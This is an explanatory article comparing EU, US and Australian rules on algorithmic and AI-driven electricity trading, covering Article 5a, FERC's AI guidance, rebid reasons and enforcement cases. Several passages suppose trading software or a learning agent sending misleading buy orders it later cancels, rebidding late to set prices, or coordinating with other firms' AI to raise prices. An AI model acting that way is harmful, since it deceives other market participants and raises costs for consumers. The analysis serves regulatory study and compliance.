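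A firm trades by algorithm if a program automatically sets terms of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, or manages the order after submission, with little or no human intervention. Programs that only forward orders to an exchange or process completed trades don't count. A firm whose trader chooses the price and quantity therefore doesn't have to declare a program that only forwards the order, unless the program also splits the order into small pieces and sends them without human intervention.

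The firm in the example must declare its software even though another company wrote it, because ACER's guidance covers ready-made products from outside suppliers. The firm must notify both ACER and the regulator of the country where it is registered. That regulator can demand a description of the trading strategy, its settings and the risk controls, and the firm must keep these records for five years. Few firms have declared an algorithm so far, and ACER warns that failing to declare one may itself breach REMIT.

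Many small firms trade on an exchange through a larger firm's account, which is called direct electronic access. The larger firm must notify the authorities that it provides this access, and its client must register as a market participant in its own right. Otherwise, a regulator investigating false buy orders might start with the larger firm, which didn't choose the strategy. ACER has found firms entering this information incorrectly, and dozens of traders with such access registered only after the Dutch regulator intervened.

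Article 5a also requires effective risk controls. The firm must test its software fully, monitor it, prepare for failures, and set limits that keep it from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. In the example, the battery can take in at most 25 MWh in a quarter-hour, so a limit of 25 MWh on open buy orders would have blocked most of the false demand.

An alarm for cancelled orders would be harder to set. ACER tracks the number of order events (each submission, change or cancellation) per completed trade, and this ratio has risen steadily in Europe's intraday electricity markets since 2016. A legitimate autobidder that updates its price with every forecast also produces many changes per trade, so the alarm would have to detect the full pattern, in which large orders on one side of the market disappear soon after a sale on the other.

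### A mistake can count as manipulation

REMIT's definition of manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The false buy orders fit this definition, so the firm would be liable even though nobody had programmed its software to place them. The firm might be able to recover the fine from its software supplier, depending on their contract.

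The Finnish energy regulator decided on 11 December 2025 that Kinect Energy's mistaken order of November 2023 had breached REMIT's ban on manipulation, even though Kinect blamed a human error and lost a great deal of money. The regulator proposed a fine to the country's Market Court, and Kinect could still appeal when ACER listed the decision. The order predates Article 5a, and nobody has shown that an algorithm wrote it. But if a misplaced factor of a thousand can breach the ban, a firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a software bug.

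In three cases in 2024, the Spanish regulator, CNMC, found that Neuro Energia, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia had used bots to flood the country's intraday market with orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. Many of the orders lacked details that the exchange, OMIE, needed to validate them. According to CNMC, the firms wanted to slow OMIE's computers so that their real sell orders would be first in the queue when new capacity on the lines to France became available. All three decisions were open to appeal.

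These bots carried out a strategy that CNMC attributes to the firms, so the cases offer little evidence about software that learns to manipulate. They do show that changing a market's design can work faster than punishment. OMIE's queue was first-come, first-served until March 2023, when it switched to ranking orders by price. This removed the reward for arriving first, more than a year before the first of the three sanctions.

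### Who watches European trades

Each day, ACER receives more than 80 million records of orders and trades. Its software generates alerts, its analysts assess some of them, and national regulators investigate and impose penalties. In the year to March 2026, ACER notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. At the end of that period, it was reviewing 453 potential breaches, some of them reported by outsiders.

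Fines over the same 12 months came to just over €1.2 million. Most of that was a single €1 million fine that the Spanish regulator imposed on Enet Energy, which received a 40% reduction for paying early. This is a small total for a market of this size, but it could reflect slow investigations as easily as good behaviour. The second article in the series, which ACER announced in August, explains how the agency is adapting its surveillance to algorithms. Until trade reports start to include algorithm codes in October 2027, investigators will often have to ask a firm which program placed an order.

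### The United States: proving intent

In the United States, FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule forbids fraud and deceit in the electricity trading that FERC regulates, including exchange trading of next-day power. Unlike a European regulator, FERC has to prove scienter, a guilty state of mind. Deliberate deception qualifies, and FERC has treated recklessness as enough since it adopted the rule in 2006.

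According to a white paper by FERC staff, summarised on JD Supra, fraud under the rule can also take place through ordinary trades on a public exchange and needn't break any specific market rule. FERC doesn't have to show that the price became artificial. An attempt is enough, so the firm could have broken the rule even if the other programs had ignored the false buy orders. A legitimate purpose doesn't excuse a trade that also had a manipulative one.

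On 19 November 2026, FERC released its 2026 Report on Enforcement, in Docket No. AD07-13-020, with an addendum on compliance. A law firm's account, Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), describes the addendum as the agency's first public guidance on AI in energy trading. It recommends that firms:

- backtest and audit strategies that AI generates, to find manipulative inputs and confirm that any problem has been fixed;
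- teach traders that market rules still apply, and that the firm is responsible for trades that AI recommended or directed;
- train their models to recognise and avoid manipulation, for example on data from past enforcement cases;
- keep the prompts and instructions used to train them, which may count as trade data that some sellers must retain for five years;
- prevent accidental misuse of information.

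If a utility owns both power lines and a trading business, and staff on both sides use the same AI assistant, the assistant might answer a trader's question with unpublished information about a line outage. FERC's rules forbid a transmission company to favour its own traders, even if nobody meant to pass the information on.

Backtesting would do little to catch the trick in the example, because recorded bids don't change in response to the false buy orders. A backtest could still reveal the pattern of orders and cancellations if someone looked for it, but an audit of live orders would be more informative. Training on past cases is also limited, because they mostly show what human traders did, and a learning agent may find a different tactic.

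### What the firm's records would prove

According to Baker Botts, FERC rejects reliance on AI both as a defence and as "a pathway around the scienter element". How people "train and monitor" the software will be critical in judging intent. The table applies this to the false buy orders, with likely arguments, not settled law, in the right-hand column.

| What the firm's records show | What FERC could argue |
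|---|---|
| Someone instructed the software to move the price with orders it would cancel | Intent |
| A trader noticed the pattern and left the software running | Knowledge |
| Alarms reported the pattern for weeks and nobody read them | Recklessness |
| The firm had tested for the pattern, and stopped the software on the first day | Probably no scienter |

The same €200 could therefore lead to a heavy penalty or to none. This gives firms a reason to monitor their software, because good records are their best defence. It could also tempt them to know as little as possible about the software, unless courts treat that ignorance as reckless.

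FERC's enforcement staff investigate suspected manipulation, and both the firm and its individual traders may be liable. The law firm Baker Botts says that, after Supreme Court rulings in 2024 and 2026, FERC can't make a final finding of manipulation unless the trading firm settles. If it doesn't settle, a federal court decides the case, with a jury if the trading firm wants one. If an algorithm found a strategy that none of the firm's employees had thought of, FERC's lawyers would have to explain to the jury how the firm could have been reckless about it.

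The guidance recommends practices and creates no new offence. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) states that it gives the views of staff, not necessarily those of the Commission. Even so, Baker Botts warns that a firm without such practices may look badly run if FERC investigates it. The addendum also covers data centres and crypto miners. Those paid for offering to cut their demand must do so when directed, so their software needs to put the grid operator's order ahead of its own schedule.

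FERC looks for suspicious trades using exchange data, reports on large futures positions and data from the organised markets, according to National Law Review's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap* (2026). Together these can reveal a firm that loses money on physical power to move a price that affects the value of its futures. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), electricity screens led to 1,920 staff reviews, 36 inquiries and 10 referrals for investigation that year, which is about one referral for every 200 reviews.

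Regulators have already penalised battery owners, among others. In April 2026, FERC approved a settlement with Terra-Gen over two Californian sites that combine a wind farm with batteries. McGuireWoods (2026) reports that FERC staff found the sites' offers in the market for ancillary services, which include reserves, had broken market rules and the Anti-Manipulation Rule. The company had also failed to report the conduct. The findings concern the strategy behind the offers, not the software.

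### Damage claims and Arizona's inquiry

If automated bidding or control damages equipment or cuts off customers, those harmed may sue. A legal guide for power generators on Mondaq (2026) suggests they could sue the supplier over a defective product, or the plant owner for negligent testing or oversight. They might also argue for strict liability, which requires no fault, if AI controls a system on which safety depends. The guide adds that ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

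US states regulate local utilities, but according to Mondaq's guide, none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, on 24 March. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. A workshop was due before the end of the year. The inquiry imposes no duties, and because it concerns utilities' operations, it would hardly affect the battery firm in the example.

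### Australia: giving a reason for each rebid

A battery can mislead Australia's electricity market with an offer that it later withdraws, even though the pool has no order book in which to display false demand. Suppose the battery's software offers 100 MW at A$80 per MWh for 18:00. The operator's published forecast shows a price of A$90, so the owner of a gas plant that needs half an hour to start leaves it off. At 17:55 the software rebids to A$600. The gas plant can't start in time, and the battery sets the price. It earns A$5,000 in five minutes, compared with A$750 at the forecast price.

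The National Electricity Rules forbid offers and rebids that are false, misleading or likely to mislead. The rules treat an offer as a statement to other firms that the firm making it won't change it unless the underlying conditions change. The firm must genuinely intend to honour the offer, or at least have a reasonable basis for it. Each rebid needs a brief, verifiable reason. For rebids close to dispatch, the firm must also record at the time what changed and when it learned of the change.

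The rule used to require "good faith". In 2011, the Federal Court dismissed the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) case against the generator Stanwell over its rebids because the AER hadn't proved bad faith. The wording in force since 2016 lets the regulator focus more on the offer and less on the trader's state of mind.

Automated bidding again makes the legal wording difficult to apply. An optimiser receives a new forecast every few minutes, so there is nearly always a genuine change to cite as the reason for a rebid. A learning agent that turns market conditions directly into a bid may produce no separate reason for it, and a reason written afterwards by another program would prove little. The best evidence of deception would be statistical, such as hundreds of evenings on which the software offered power at low prices and rebid only when it was too late for others to respond. Checking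 the reasons one by one is impractical because, at 200,000 rebids a day, an official who spent a minute on each would get through only 480 in an eight-hour shift.

In March 2026, the AER began a review of the guideline that explains these duties (AER 2026). A December 2024 rule change on bringing price-responsive resources into the market prompted the review, but the regulator also raised auto-bidding, battery rebids and changes to ramp rates. It asked firms how they use AI in bidding, to help it form a position. It had to complete the required amendments by 30 September 2026. The proposed label for automated rebids would help investigators decide which software to examine, but it wouldn't show whether a bid was misleading.

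### The three systems compared

| | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm declares | Algorithmic trading, and any direct access it provides | No register in FERC's AI guidance | A reason for each rebid; the AER proposed a label for automated ones |
| Controls on software | Required by Article 5a | Recommended by FERC | No separate list; offers need a genuine basis |
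| Records | Strategy, settings and controls, for five years | Trade data for five years, possibly including prompts | Reasons for rebids, with extra detail close to dispatch |
| Who investigates | National regulators, with alerts from ACER | FERC | AER |
| What they must prove | The order gave, or was likely to give, a misleading signal | Deception, with intent or recklessness | The offer was false, misleading or likely to mislead |
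| Who is liable | The firm that traded | The firm, and possibly its traders | The firm that submitted the offer |

The false buy orders would be easiest to punish in Europe, where their effect is enough to break the law. In the United States, the outcome would depend heavily on what the firm knew. In the Australian version of the case, it would depend on whether the first offer had a genuine basis.

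### When everyone obeys the rules

The rules in all three systems target firms that mislead the market, but an overshoot can happen without any firm doing so. Suppose a European grid is 100 MW short and ten firms each discharge a 15 MW battery in response to the imbalance price. Their combined 150 MW turns the shortage into a 50 MW surplus. Yet each firm delivered its power and responded to an accurate price, and any one of them acting alone would have reduced the shortage to 85 MW.

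It would also be hard to blame any single firm. If any one of the ten had not acted, the grid would still have had a surplus of 35 MW. European balancing rules require firms to keep to their schedules or help the system, and each firm could say it was trying to help. American regulators would find no deception or guilty state of mind to prove.

Europe's register may not cover software that makes batteries respond to the imbalance price. Article 5a covers programs that place or manage orders, and a battery can respond to that price without placing one. On that reading, a firm could have contributed to the Dutch reserve swings with a program it never had to declare.

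For firms that do place orders, Article 5a offers a partial answer because it requires controls that keep a system from contributing to a disorderly market. A regulator could argue that a firm breaches this duty if its software keeps joining the same harmful rush of orders, even if it isn't the sole cause. But a firm can't see its competitors' programs, so it may not be able to predict a rush. A supplier whose software runs dozens of batteries knows more, but the duties in the table don't apply to suppliers as such.

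Two firms that use similar trading software can both hold back energy, and so raise prices, without any agreement between them. Mondaq's guide warns that even unintentional coordination between generators' AI models could lead to allegations of collusion or manipulation. A regulator would still have to prove that one of the firms broke a rule.

The Dutch ramp limit avoids these difficulties because it applies whether or not the owner did anything wrong. An inspector only has to check how fast a battery changed its output. The British load control check also covers effects on the wider grid, but firms must judge those effects themselves.

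### The case against further rules

The industry's best argument is that the existing bans already cover automated trading. ACER and FERC both say so, and the Spanish regulator punished the use of bots under rules written before Article 5a. None of the enforcement cases described here involved a program that learned to manipulate without being told to. A special offence for AI would add little, and firms could spend years arguing about whether it covers an optimiser that uses a machine-learned forecast.

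New rules could also discourage useful software. ACER credits algorithmic trading with more competition, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and fewer human errors. Part of that list comes from an EU law on financial markets, so it is weak evidence about electricity, but the Finnish order shows that manual bidding has risks too. According to FERC's report, AI with good compliance may "enhance" market integrity.

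Small firms pay the most for compliance relative to their size. If independent testing of each software update cost €50,000 and a supplier released four updates a year, a firm with a 10 MW battery that tested each one itself would pay €20,000 per megawatt a year, while a firm with 500 MW would pay €400. Small owners might respond by handing their bidding to a large supplier, which would leave more of the market running similar software. A supplier could instead test each update once for all its customers, but a mistake in the test would then affect all of them.

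These arguments are stronger against new conduct rules than against disclosure. Fluence and Tesla say that harmful coordination isn't happening or can't happen without human help, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which program wrote which bid. Fluence's objection that firms would label every rebid as automated is a reason to ask for more specific details, such as the supplier, the software version and any setting that a trader changed. The software's logs should already contain most of this.
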